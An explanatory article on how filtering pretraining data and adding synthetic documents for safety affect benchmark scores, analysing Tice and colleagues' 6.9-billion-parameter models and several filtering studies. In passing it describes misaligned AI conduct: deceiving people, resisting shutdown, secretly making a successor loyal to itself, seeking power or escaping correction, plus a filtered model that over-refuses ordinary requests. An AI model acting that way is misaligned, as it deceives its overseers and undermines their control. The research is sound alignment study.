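# The capability cost of changing pretraining data for safety, and whether tuned benchmarks can measure it

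## How pretraining data is changed for safety, and how capability is scored

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It gets most of its knowledge, and much of its behavior, from the documents its developers train it on. Developers have always selected those documents with capability in mind. Some safety researchers now remove certain kinds of text, or add others, so that the model behaves better or lacks dangerous knowledge. A change of this sort is a data intervention, and the usual worry is that it will make the model less capable.

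One motive for such interventions is the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment. The web contains a great deal of AI discourse (factual or fictional text about AI systems), and much of it shows them deceiving people or resisting shutdown. According to the hypothesis, a model trained on such text will tend to behave like the AIs in it when told to act as an AI assistant. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, described it as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence for it.

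### The stages of training

Training has several stages, and developers can intervene at any of them. The first and by far the longest is pretraining, in which the model processes hundreds of billions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the web. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments.

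The next stage is midtraining, which some call annealing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the former and more than the latter. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the data shifting from general web text towards a smaller, better selection with more code, science and reasoning, while the learning rate drops quickly to almost zero. Many developers also use the stage to lengthen the passages a model can handle at once, which *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists among its main functions.

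Some developers add continued pretraining, a short extra run on raw text after midtraining. At this point the model is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then a method that rewards better answers over worse ones.

Tice and colleagues pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a public collection of web text. Midtraining used 50 billion tokens. At its start, they raised the learning rate again to three quarters of its earlier peak, then lowered it to zero. Some models had 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, and the last step, direct preference optimisation, used about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

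A model's data mix is the set of sources it trains on and each source's share. In the midtraining stage just described, half the tokens were long documents from DCLM, 48% came from another web-based collection, ClimbMix, and 2% were multiple-choice questions with answers. Developers commonly choose these shares by comparing benchmark scores across candidate mixes. Any intervention changes the shares, including those of text it wasn't meant to affect.

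### Filtering

Before training begins, filtering removes documents that match some criterion. The method of finding them that takes the least compute is a blocklist, a list of terms that a program searches for in every document.

Tice and colleagues compiled their list of filter terms by hand. About 220 of the terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "RLHF", each remove any document that contains them. The others remove a document only if it contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers aimed to catch all 230 hand-labelled documents about misaligned AI, or about other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. The finished list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

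The list of terms was designed to miss nothing, so it also flags many harmless documents. The flagged documents were mainly about science, software, biology, the military and government. One published example is a news item about a public meeting on defence ethics, with a mine-seeking robot in the picture caption. "Transformer" is on the list as a machine-learning term, but it presumably removes some electrical engineering too. Tice and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know whether AI discourse matters at all, and they say such a blunt filter is probably unsuitable for production. The bluntness makes capability scores harder to interpret, because if a model trained on the filtered data scores lower, the cause could be the missing AI discourse or the missing technical prose.

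A second stage makes the filter more precise. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, were after a different target, biological knowledge that could serve as a stepping stone to weapons, and their procedure ran as follows:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject and extracted key terms for a blocklist.
2. A program searched the whole corpus. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, went straight through.
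3. A classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples, gave each remaining document a probability of belonging to the unwanted kind.
4. Documents above a threshold came out.

On the midtraining data the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. With the classifier behind it the figure fell to 4.96%.

A model trained on a tenth less text may do worse regardless of what the removed text was about, so researchers replace what they remove. Tice and colleagues drew replacements at random from the documents that survived filtering, so their filtered pretraining corpus has 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion are unique and the rest are repeats. In their two-stage version, O'Brien and colleagues chose replacements from documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, to keep roughly the same amount of scientific text. This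 is the more careful way to preserve capability, because random replacement leaves the corpus with less technical writing than it had before, whatever the filter was for.

### Upsampling

Upsampling raises the share of one kind of text in the pretraining data. The web has few accounts of AI systems behaving well under pressure, so researchers generate them with other language models.

Tice and colleagues began with blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, used these to write 2,671 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned course of action. For example, an AI that helps design its successor could secretly make it loyal to itself. Several other models then wrote thousands of documents for each scenario, in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned option, with reasons for avoiding the alternative. The documents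 are news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film synopses. A parallel set shows the AI taking the misaligned option, so that the experimenters could test the hypothesis in both directions. Together, the two sets contain nearly 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens.

The last step is to add one of the sets to the ordinary data at a small share, here about 1%. End-to-end upsampling adds 5 billion tokens of these documents to the 500 billion of pretraining, and another 500 million in midtraining. Tice and colleagues also trained models with the synthetic documents added later, some only in midtraining and others only in continued pretraining. In continued pretraining, the documents made up half of the 1 billion tokens, and text repeated from midtraining made up the rest.

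At one per cent of the training data, these documents displace very little other text. But they differ from web text in more than their subject. A handful of models generated them, with an average of about 2,800 aligned versions per scenario, so much of the prose is similar. A change in the trained model's scores could come from the documents' content about AI or just from the fact that they are synthetic and repetitive.

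### Seven benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed rule for marking them. Tice and colleagues ran seven benchmarks on their models after post-training. The last column of the table gives the number of "shots", or worked examples, they put in the prompt before each question.

| Benchmark | What it asks | What counts as correct | Score from guessing | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
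| MMLU | Exam-style questions in 57 subjects | The right option out of four | 25% | 0 |
| ARC Easy | School science questions | The right option, nearly always out of four | About 25% | 25 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems in words, with several steps | The right final number | Near 0% | 10 |
| PIQA | Which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal | The right option out of two | 50% | 10 |
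| IFEval | Requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word | A program confirms that the answer meets the conditions | No fixed level | 0 |
| PopQA | Short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure | The answer contains an accepted name | Near 0% | 10 |
| CUTE | Spelling words out; inserting, deleting or swapping letters | The exact answer | Low, but above 0%, because some tasks have only two possible answers | 5 |

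Of these benchmarks, MMLU has the most direct link to pretraining data. Students collected its questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the benchmark with the stated purpose of testing how well models extract useful knowledge from the huge corpora they train on. Filtering out relevant textbooks should therefore lower MMLU scores, at least in the subjects those textbooks cover.

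Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests using the probability the model assigns to each option, or to each option's letter, instead of having it write an answer. The most probable option counts as the model's answer. Some of the score then reflects familiarity with the format. A base model may complete a sentence about photosynthesis correctly but do little better than chance when the same fact is tested as a choice between A, B, C and D. For this reason, Tice and colleagues put 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining and repeated them in post-training.

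The guessing level changes what a score means. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives random accuracy on MMLU as 25%, so a model at 30% has shown very little. If *s* is the score and *c* the score from guessing, the share of the available distance that a model has covered is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, a score of 60% becomes 0.60 on GSM8K, 0.47 on MMLU and 0.20 on PIQA. A five-point drop from 60% therefore removes a twelfth of the model's above-guessing score on GSM8K and half of it on PIQA. Tice and colleagues summarise their results with a plain average over the seven benchmarks, which treats the two drops as equal.

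IFEval does not fit the formula because a model that ignores a request will still meet some conditions by chance, such as a minimum length, but not others. It also measures instruction following, which post-training teaches directly, so it is a less obvious place to look for damage from pretraining data.

### The safety tax

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is what developers spend or lose by making a system safe, compared with building it without the safety measure. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since what they spend or lose may be time, computing power or performance as well as money. For data interventions, it helps to separate the capability lost from the effort added.

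In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, defines a performance tax as the drop in performance on a capability from an unaligned model to a more aligned one. The tax is measured separately for each capability, so a model can get worse at arithmetic but not at reading. It can also be negative; Leike notes that safety fine-tuning has sometimes raised benchmark scores. He prefers to express the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it answers, to match the unaligned model's performance, because that can be converted into money. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch to a rival's model.

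He divides effort further into the expense of developing the safety measure and the delay before release. Data interventions seem inexpensive to develop. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues ran used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model, and Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for each billion tokens of synthetic text. When in training the intervention happens matters more, because an end-to-end intervention requires training the model from the beginning, at about $35,000 a run even for their small models, whereas continued pretraining can start from an existing model.

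The effect on performance is harder to settle because nobody observes capability directly. Suppose a developer adds 1% synthetic documents to the pretraining data and the ARC Easy score drops by three points. The developer can't tell from the drop alone what the model has lost, if anything. The model may have learned less school science or become worse at choosing among lettered options. The old data mix may have suited that particular test unusually well. Training on the same data in a different order might also have lowered the score by three points.

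## The 6.9-billion-parameter experiment and its benchmark scores

The debate over capability costs relies heavily on one set of models. Tice and colleagues released their paper in January 2026, revised it in February and then took it to ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites it as a recent investigation of self-fulfilling misalignment. The conference abstract repeats the preprint's main safety result but contains no capability scores. The scores below come from the preprint and match those in *Alignment Pretraining Model Suite*, the description that Geodesic Research, the group behind the paper, published with its models.

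### Eleven models from five pretraining runs

The comparison covers eleven models. Two were trained without synthetic text. One is an unfiltered baseline, and the other was trained on the same amount of data, filtered with the blocklist.

Tice and colleagues also trained the other nine models on synthetic documents, using three variants that added the documents end-to-end, only in midtraining, or only in continued pretraining. The two late variants used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the end-to-end variant. Each variant was trained with aligned documents on both the unfiltered and filtered corpora, and with misaligned documents on the unfiltered corpus only. Every model then received the same post-training.

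A late variant doesn't need its own pretraining run, because it can start from a baseline's checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. According to Geodesic Research's list of checkpoints, the eleven models come from five pretraining runs.

| Text in the pretraining run | Models that start from it |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered baseline; aligned text in midtraining; aligned text in continued pretraining; misaligned text in midtraining; misaligned text in continued pretraining |
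| Filtered | Filtered baseline; filtered with aligned text in midtraining; filtered with aligned text in continued pretraining |
| Unfiltered plus aligned documents | Aligned text end-to-end |
| Filtered plus aligned documents | Filtered with aligned text end-to-end |
| Unfiltered plus misaligned documents | Misaligned text end-to-end |

The first checkpoint in the table is named "deep-ignorance-pretraining-stage-unfiltered", so the team evidently reused it from the *Deep Ignorance* project of O'Brien and colleagues. The team also closely followed that project's training settings.

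A complete run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about $35,000 at an assumed $1.75 an hour. The researchers trained each variant only once, with one random seed, citing the expense. Repeating all five pretraining runs, with one post-trained model from each, would have added about $175,000.

### What the aligned text achieved

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment by turning the 2,671 scenarios behind the synthetic documents into test questions that ask a model to choose between the two actions. The misaligned action would usually help the AI keep its goals, gain power or escape correction. The unfiltered base model chose it 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model trained with aligned text end-to-end 9%. On a further 1,503 questions, which come from a textbook and have no matching documents, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6% respectively.

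A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The 9% is too far below that to be the result of guessing. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to it, so that score may partly reflect a small model's poor understanding of the questions, as well as any tendency towards misalignment.

After post-training, the aligned models still choose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. When a system prompt tells the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chooses the misaligned action in 34% of cases and the end-to-end aligned model in 9%. The continued-pretraining variant also reaches 9%, with less than a tenth of the synthetic text, and the midtraining variant reaches 14%. Without a system prompt, the rates are 13% for the end-to-end model, 15% for the continued-pretraining variant and 24% for the midtraining variant. A developer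 could therefore get most of the safety benefit from a short run at the end of base-model training, so the capability scores of the two late variants matter at least as much as those of the end-to-end model.

### The capability scores

Tice and colleagues ran the seven benchmarks on the post-trained models. They used the same sampling settings and worked examples for every model, chosen to suit the models as a group. The table below gives the scores as fractions of 1. The last two columns, newly calculated from the rounded entries, give the plain average as a percentage and its difference from the unfiltered baseline in percentage points.

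| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 49.3 | – |
| Filtered baseline | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 47.9 | −1.4 |
| Aligned, end-to-end | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 44.7 | −4.6 |
| Aligned, midtraining | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 47.1 | −2.1 |
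| Aligned, continued pretraining | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 47.4 | −1.9 |
| Filtered + aligned, end-to-end | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 46.7 | −2.6 |
| Filtered + aligned, midtraining | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 48.4 | −0.9 |
| Filtered + aligned, continued pretraining | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 47.7 | −1.6 |
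| Misaligned, end-to-end | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 46.0 | −3.3 |
| Misaligned, midtraining | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 47.9 | −1.4 |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 48.9 | −0.4 |

The filtered baseline and all nine models with synthetic text have lower averages than the unfiltered baseline. The largest loss is 4.6 points, for aligned text end-to-end. Geodesic Research puts the reduction at "at most" 4 points, presumably by subtracting the two published averages, 0.45 and 0.49, after rounding. Because the entries have only two decimals, the exact loss could be between about 3.6 and 5.0 points, but a loss of 4.0 or less would require most of the rounding errors to be in the same direction. The correction is small, but 4 is a poor choice of ceiling because the best estimate is above it.

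The losses also vary widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. In the end-to-end aligned model, PIQA and ARC Easy each drop by 11 points and GSM8K by 5, while no other benchmark moves by more than 2. PIQA has only two options, so the model's score of 0.55 is barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. With the rescaling described earlier, its above-guessing score falls from 0.32 to 0.10 on PIQA, a loss of about two thirds, and from 0.80 to 0.65 on ARC Easy, a loss of less than a fifth.

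PopQA, by contrast, can hardly fall, because even the unfiltered baseline answers only 11% of questions correctly. IFEval depends largely on post-training, which was the same for every model. These are two of the seven benchmarks in the average, and they dilute any change in the other five. The average end-to-end loss on those five is 6.2 points.

For filtering alone, half of the total drop in scores comes from CUTE, a test of spelling and letter manipulation that has no obvious connection with AI discourse. MMLU stays at 0.53, which is a little surprising because the blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the data, and the removed documents leaned towards science and software. This is a good result for the filter, although scores given to two decimals could hide a small change.

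These models are weak for their size, so a difference of a few points between them is limited evidence about a stronger model. The unfiltered baseline scores 0.35 on GSM8K, while OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose post-training data the team used, scores 0.86. Llama 2 7B, an older model that Meta trained on about four times as many tokens, averages 45.3% on the seven benchmarks, just above the end-to-end aligned model.

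### The published summary and the MMLU scores

Tice and colleagues conclude that aligned text carries a "minimal safety tax". They report that scores fell by an average of 2 to 4 points, with "notable variance across benchmarks". They concede that the models sometimes do worse on reasoning tests such as PIQA, but call the regressions "far from catastrophic". They suggest that the added text may have moved the data away from a mix whose developers had tuned it on several of the same benchmarks. Most of this describes the scores fairly, if generously.

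Their account of MMLU is harder to accept. They write that MMLU and IFEval "remain largely consistent", and infer that aligned text does not obviously degrade factual recall or instruction following. This is right for IFEval and fits the end-to-end model's 2-point loss on MMLU, but both late variants on unfiltered data fall from 0.53 to 0.47 on MMLU. Since guessing on this four-option test would score 0.25, a 6-point drop is about a fifth of the baseline's score above guessing. It is also the continued-pretraining variant's largest drop on any benchmark, and nearly half of its total loss.

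The discrepancy matters because MMLU is the main test here of knowledge from pretraining. PopQA, the only other test of factual recall, can barely detect a loss. The statement about factual recall therefore has the least support for the late variants, which developers would find easiest to adopt.

The 6-point drop in MMLU occurred in both unfiltered variants that were trained on aligned text late, and a summary of the capability results should have mentioned it. Adding synthetic documents late in training does not always cause such a drop, however. MMLU fell by only 1 point, to 0.52, when the researchers added aligned text late to the filtered corpus, and it was 0.52 or 0.53 when they added misaligned text late to the unfiltered corpus.

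### Which comparisons are clean

Attributing a lower score to a data intervention requires two models that differ in nothing else. Geodesic Research describes all the models as having identical pretraining and midtraining setups apart from their AI discourse. The models do share settings such as the learning rate and the number of parameters, but their training runs were not quite identical in other respects.

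The end-to-end variants had their own pretraining runs, with the ordinary documents in a different order. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this reshuffling may have affected the scores, and with one seed per variant they could not estimate by how much. The filtered baseline also had a separate run, on a corpus with a tenth of its text replaced. The 1.4-point loss for filtering and the 4.6-point loss for aligned text end-to-end, the largest in the table, therefore both come from comparisons across pretraining runs, and their causes are among the least certain.

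Late variants are easier to interpret. Those on unfiltered data start from the same pretraining checkpoint as the unfiltered baseline, so the first 500 billion tokens can't explain any difference from the baseline. The midtraining variants had separate midtraining runs, and adding half a billion tokens presumably changed the order of the rest. The continued-pretraining variants also share the baseline's midtraining, so they differ from it only in the last billion tokens and in chance variation from post-training.

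The baseline is not a perfect control, because it had no continued pretraining. In that extra run, the learning rate rises again to three quarters of its original peak before returning to zero, which could disturb a finished model regardless of the text it trains on. The variant trained on misaligned documents helps separate this effect from the effect of the aligned text. It had the same extra run, with the same number of synthetic tokens, produced by the same procedure and in the same forms, and its average is only 0.4 points below the baseline. The aligned variant averages 1.4 points below the misaligned one, and half of that gap comes from MMLU, where the aligned variant scores 0.47 and the misaligned one 0.52.

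This comparison is the experiment's closest test of whether the documents' content matters. It suggests a modest loss of capability specific to the aligned text, but it involves only one pair of models. PIQA shows no such difference. The aligned and misaligned variants have the same PIQA score when the documents are added in midtraining (0.58) or continued pretraining (0.63), and they differ by one point when the documents are included end-to-end. All six scores are below the baseline's 0.66. If the synthetic text lowered PIQA scores in these models, it seems to have made no difference whether the AI in the documents behaved well or badly.

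The late variants of the filtered models start from the filtered checkpoint, so they should be compared with the filtered baseline, which changes the result. Against that baseline, aligned text raises the average by 0.6 points when added in midtraining and lowers it by 0.1 when added in continued pretraining. Late upsampling on this corpus therefore does not meaningfully lower the average, although ARC Easy falls by 4 points in both variants.

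The drops also occur on different benchmarks in the two corpora. On unfiltered data, adding aligned text end-to-end lowers PIQA and ARC Easy by 11 points each. On filtered data, the same kind of intervention leaves both scores a point above the filtered baseline but lowers GSM8K by 11 points. Some of these double-digit drops may have little to do with the content of the synthetic documents. Aligned documents could also interact with the ordinary AI discourse in the unfiltered corpus, harming physical common sense when that discourse is present and arithmetic when it is absent, but this seems less likely because no obvious mechanism would produce that pattern.

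## The view that the cost is negligible

Most teams that have changed pretraining data for safety report little or no loss of general capability. Tice and colleagues call the loss from their aligned documents minimal, and several groups that filter out dangerous knowledge report no measurable general loss. Besides the growing number of experiments, people who hold this view have two general reasons to expect such results.

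One reason for this view is that little of the text changes. Synthetic documents about AI make up about 1% of the tokens in Tice and colleagues' end-to-end models. If these documents replaced ordinary text and taught the models nothing useful, the models would be about as capable as models trained on 1% less text. Benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of training text. A clear improvement usually takes several times as much text, so the effect of losing 1% should be too small to see.

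The other reason is that web text is redundant. Thousands of pages explain photosynthesis, so a filter that removes a few because they also mention a robot leaves plenty of others. Researchers also replace the text they remove.

These arguments are sound, but they leave out some ways that changing the data could reduce capability. The argument from share covers only the loss of ordinary text, not any harm from the new documents themselves, which could, for example, narrow the model's writing style. The share can also be much larger late in training. In Tice and colleagues' continued pretraining, aligned documents made up half of the tokens. Redundancy protects only knowledge that also appears in text the filter keeps, so a filter that removes nearly every document on a subject will remove the knowledge too. Researchers want this when the subject is weapons, but only experiments can show whether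 neighbouring subjects suffer.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues published the fullest set of scores. They trained five models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on unfiltered data and four on data filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. The four cover every combination of two filters and two training stages. The cruder filter, which uses only the blocklist of 6,178 biological terms, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The finer filter adds the classifier described earlier. All five models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the researchers repeated a little text in the filtered corpora to make up the difference.

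The researchers tested general capability with MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. In HellaSwag, it picks the plausible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. The last two columns of the table give scores on the hazardous biology, first as ordinary multiple choice and then with each answer scored separately, so that the model can't compare the options. All figures are percentages.

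| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of the four | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 | 42.97 | 36.34 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 | 35.37 | 24.44 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 | 33.99 | 26.77 |
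| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 | 35.25 | 25.74 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 | 36.75 | 25.19 |

On the hazardous questions, all four filtered models score 6 to 9 points lower than the unfiltered model in multiple choice, and they fall to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, when the answers are scored separately. Three of the four have a higher general average than the unfiltered model, and the fourth is half a point lower. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view that filtering barely reduces general capability.

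The averages overstate the filtered models' performance, however, because most of the gains come from LAMBADA, where one filtered model beats the unfiltered one by 7 points. Removing virology should not make a model better at finishing stories, so the gain is probably luck or a side effect of the replacement text. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models' averages are between 0.8 points below and 0.2 points above the unfiltered model's, so any loss in capability is still very small.

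The MMLU results are less favourable, since all four filtered models score lower than the unfiltered model. The size of the loss seems to depend on the midtraining filter. The two models whose midtraining data went through only the blocklist lose 1.7 and 1.8 points, about a twelfth of the unfiltered model's score above guessing. The two whose midtraining data also went through the classifier lose 0.1 and 1.0 points. Academic papers and Wikipedia make up about 30% of this midtraining mix, so a crude biological blocklist would remove a good deal of ordinary science from it.

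Some of the MMLU loss is deliberate, since the benchmark includes virology and other biology. O'Brien and colleagues excluded four such subjects from their main analysis and found no apparent net loss across the rest of their general tests. But those subjects contain only about 5% of MMLU's questions, so they would have to fall by more than 30 points to lower the whole score by 1.7 points on their own. That would put a model of this strength below chance, so other subjects, most likely medical ones, must also have fallen. The researchers concluded that filtering with the classifier generally does less harm to general scores, and they warned that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

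Another of their experiments suggests that the filtered models lost facts but could still use them when given them. The researchers wrote 1,000 hazardous biology questions with the help of a language model and gave the models a passage containing each answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking, a safety method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, made models worse at finding the answers, although it affected the general benchmarks about as little as filtering did. A developer who compares data filtering with other safety methods, rather than with doing nothing, may therefore find it attractive even if it slightly reduces capability.

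In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different design. To remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they fine-tuned a small language model to score each document for harmfulness and dropped the documents above a threshold. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of training examples for each. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so they did not need to repeat text to replace the dropped documents, which makes this comparison cleaner than most.

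The filter reduced accuracy on questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy above chance fell by a third. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of five harmless tests, which covered prose, computer code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. For prose and code they measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each next token. Perplexity can show a slight change across a large body of text, whereas a multiple-choice score changes only when the model chooses a different option.

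The evidence is harder to assess because Chen and colleagues published the results on harmless tasks only as plots. They describe the model as "medium" in size and do not report what share of the text they removed. They tried several filters and thresholds, and mathematics scores went down at some thresholds and up at others. Their main result, that no score on harmless tasks dropped significantly, comes from one threshold they selected. Selecting one setting from several tends to make the capability loss look a little smaller than it would in a fresh run. At the more aggressive settings, the main loss was in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the removed text.

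In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of informal posts, O'Brien was pleased that both teams had reached the same broad conclusion despite their different methods. He added that this made OpenAI's negative results with data filtering harder to explain.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

If filtering mainly reduces capability in subjects near the target, a more precise filter should reduce it less. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by removing individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

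Documents are hard to filter because many of them mix wanted and unwanted text. One sample that Rathi and Radford used to train their classifier is about growing vegetables with little water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella only in passing. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page. Keeping it lets some medical text through, and models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter strict enough to catch such passages also removes a lot of harmless text around them.

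Token filtering avoids this choice. A classifier estimates, for each token in its context, whether it conveys medical knowledge, so that "virus" can count as medical in one sentence and not in a sentence about computer security. The training run then treats the medical tokens in one of two ways:

1. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context for the rest of the page, but training does not adjust its parameters to predict them.
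2. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. The surrounding text becomes less coherent, but no medical content reaches the model.

To compare the two kinds of filter, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, using filters of varying strictness that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured how well each model predicted medical and biological text. When models predicted medical text equally badly, those trained with token filtering consistently predicted biological text better. Token filtering therefore did less unintended harm to capability, at least by this measure and at this model size.

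At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering had a different advantage over document filtering. It removed more medical knowledge, while the two filtered models did equally well on the subjects that the researchers wanted to keep. The token-filtered model was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for the document-filtered model. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to guessing. Their MMLU scores fell slightly on biology questions but not on other science questions or non-science questions.

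These are small models, and Rathi and Radford report multiple-choice scores only for the largest, because even the unfiltered versions of the smaller ones scored too low to show the effect of filtering. They also found a side effect of document filtering that none of the usual capability benchmarks would catch. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model did, although the two filtered models would have looked equally good to a developer who checked only MMLU.

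### From hazardous knowledge to AI discourse

All three filtering studies removed scientific or medical knowledge. Removing AI discourse raises some of the same concerns, and the results are most relevant to the concern about how much text is removed. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of the documents from the same web collection that Tice and colleagues later filtered, and both groups trained models of the same size. The average scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models fell by half a point at most. Discarding and replacing that much web text is therefore unlikely to do broad damage because of the amount alone.

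The results are weaker evidence about subjects closely related to the removed text. Removing medicine slightly lowered biology scores, and removing weapons information put chemistry and biology at most risk. If the pattern holds for AI discourse, the subjects most at risk would be software, machine learning and perhaps the other fields that Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged, such as military affairs and government. Neither their seven benchmarks nor the four general ones in the table above include a programming test. Chen and colleagues tested code, but after removing text about weapons, which has little to do with programming. A model that knows little about AI might also be less useful to people who work on it, and MMLU has only a small number of questions on machine learning.

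The filters also differ in purpose. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as producing toxic text. They suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, and less well against propensities, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. Filtering AI discourse targets a propensity. Stories and arguments about AI misbehaviour appear in many kinds of text, so a filter meant to remove them all has to be broad, which makes it more likely to also remove useful text.

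Token filtering might help, because it could remove a sentence about a rogue computer from an otherwise useful page. It would help less with a novel whose whole plot suggests that AIs betray people, because that idea isn't confined to particular tokens. For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest the narrower target of research papers that describe effective strategies for misaligned behaviour, and documents that encourage it. Such a filter would presumably remove far less than 9% of the corpus, and I expect its effect on general capability would be closer to the best results for filtering hazardous knowledge.

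### Adding text to larger models

Filtering studies can't show how much capability a model loses when developers add synthetic documents, and far fewer experiments have measured this. The largest model in a published test is OpenAI's. In March 2026, OpenAI used documents that Tice and colleagues had generated to train a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it had released in 2025. After ordinary pretraining, one version trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage. The researchers did not mix ordinary text with the synthetic documents.

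All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. OpenAI tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. It reports that all three scored as it would expect for their size and training, and that they "don't differ significantly from each other in terms of general capabilities".

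This gives some support to the view that the cost is negligible. The tests are much harder than those Tice and colleagues used, the model is far stronger, and training for a stretch on only synthetic stories and articles about AI would seem likely to damage capabilities. But OpenAI published no scores or intervals for either test, so readers can't tell whether the three versions scored within half a point of each other or within five.

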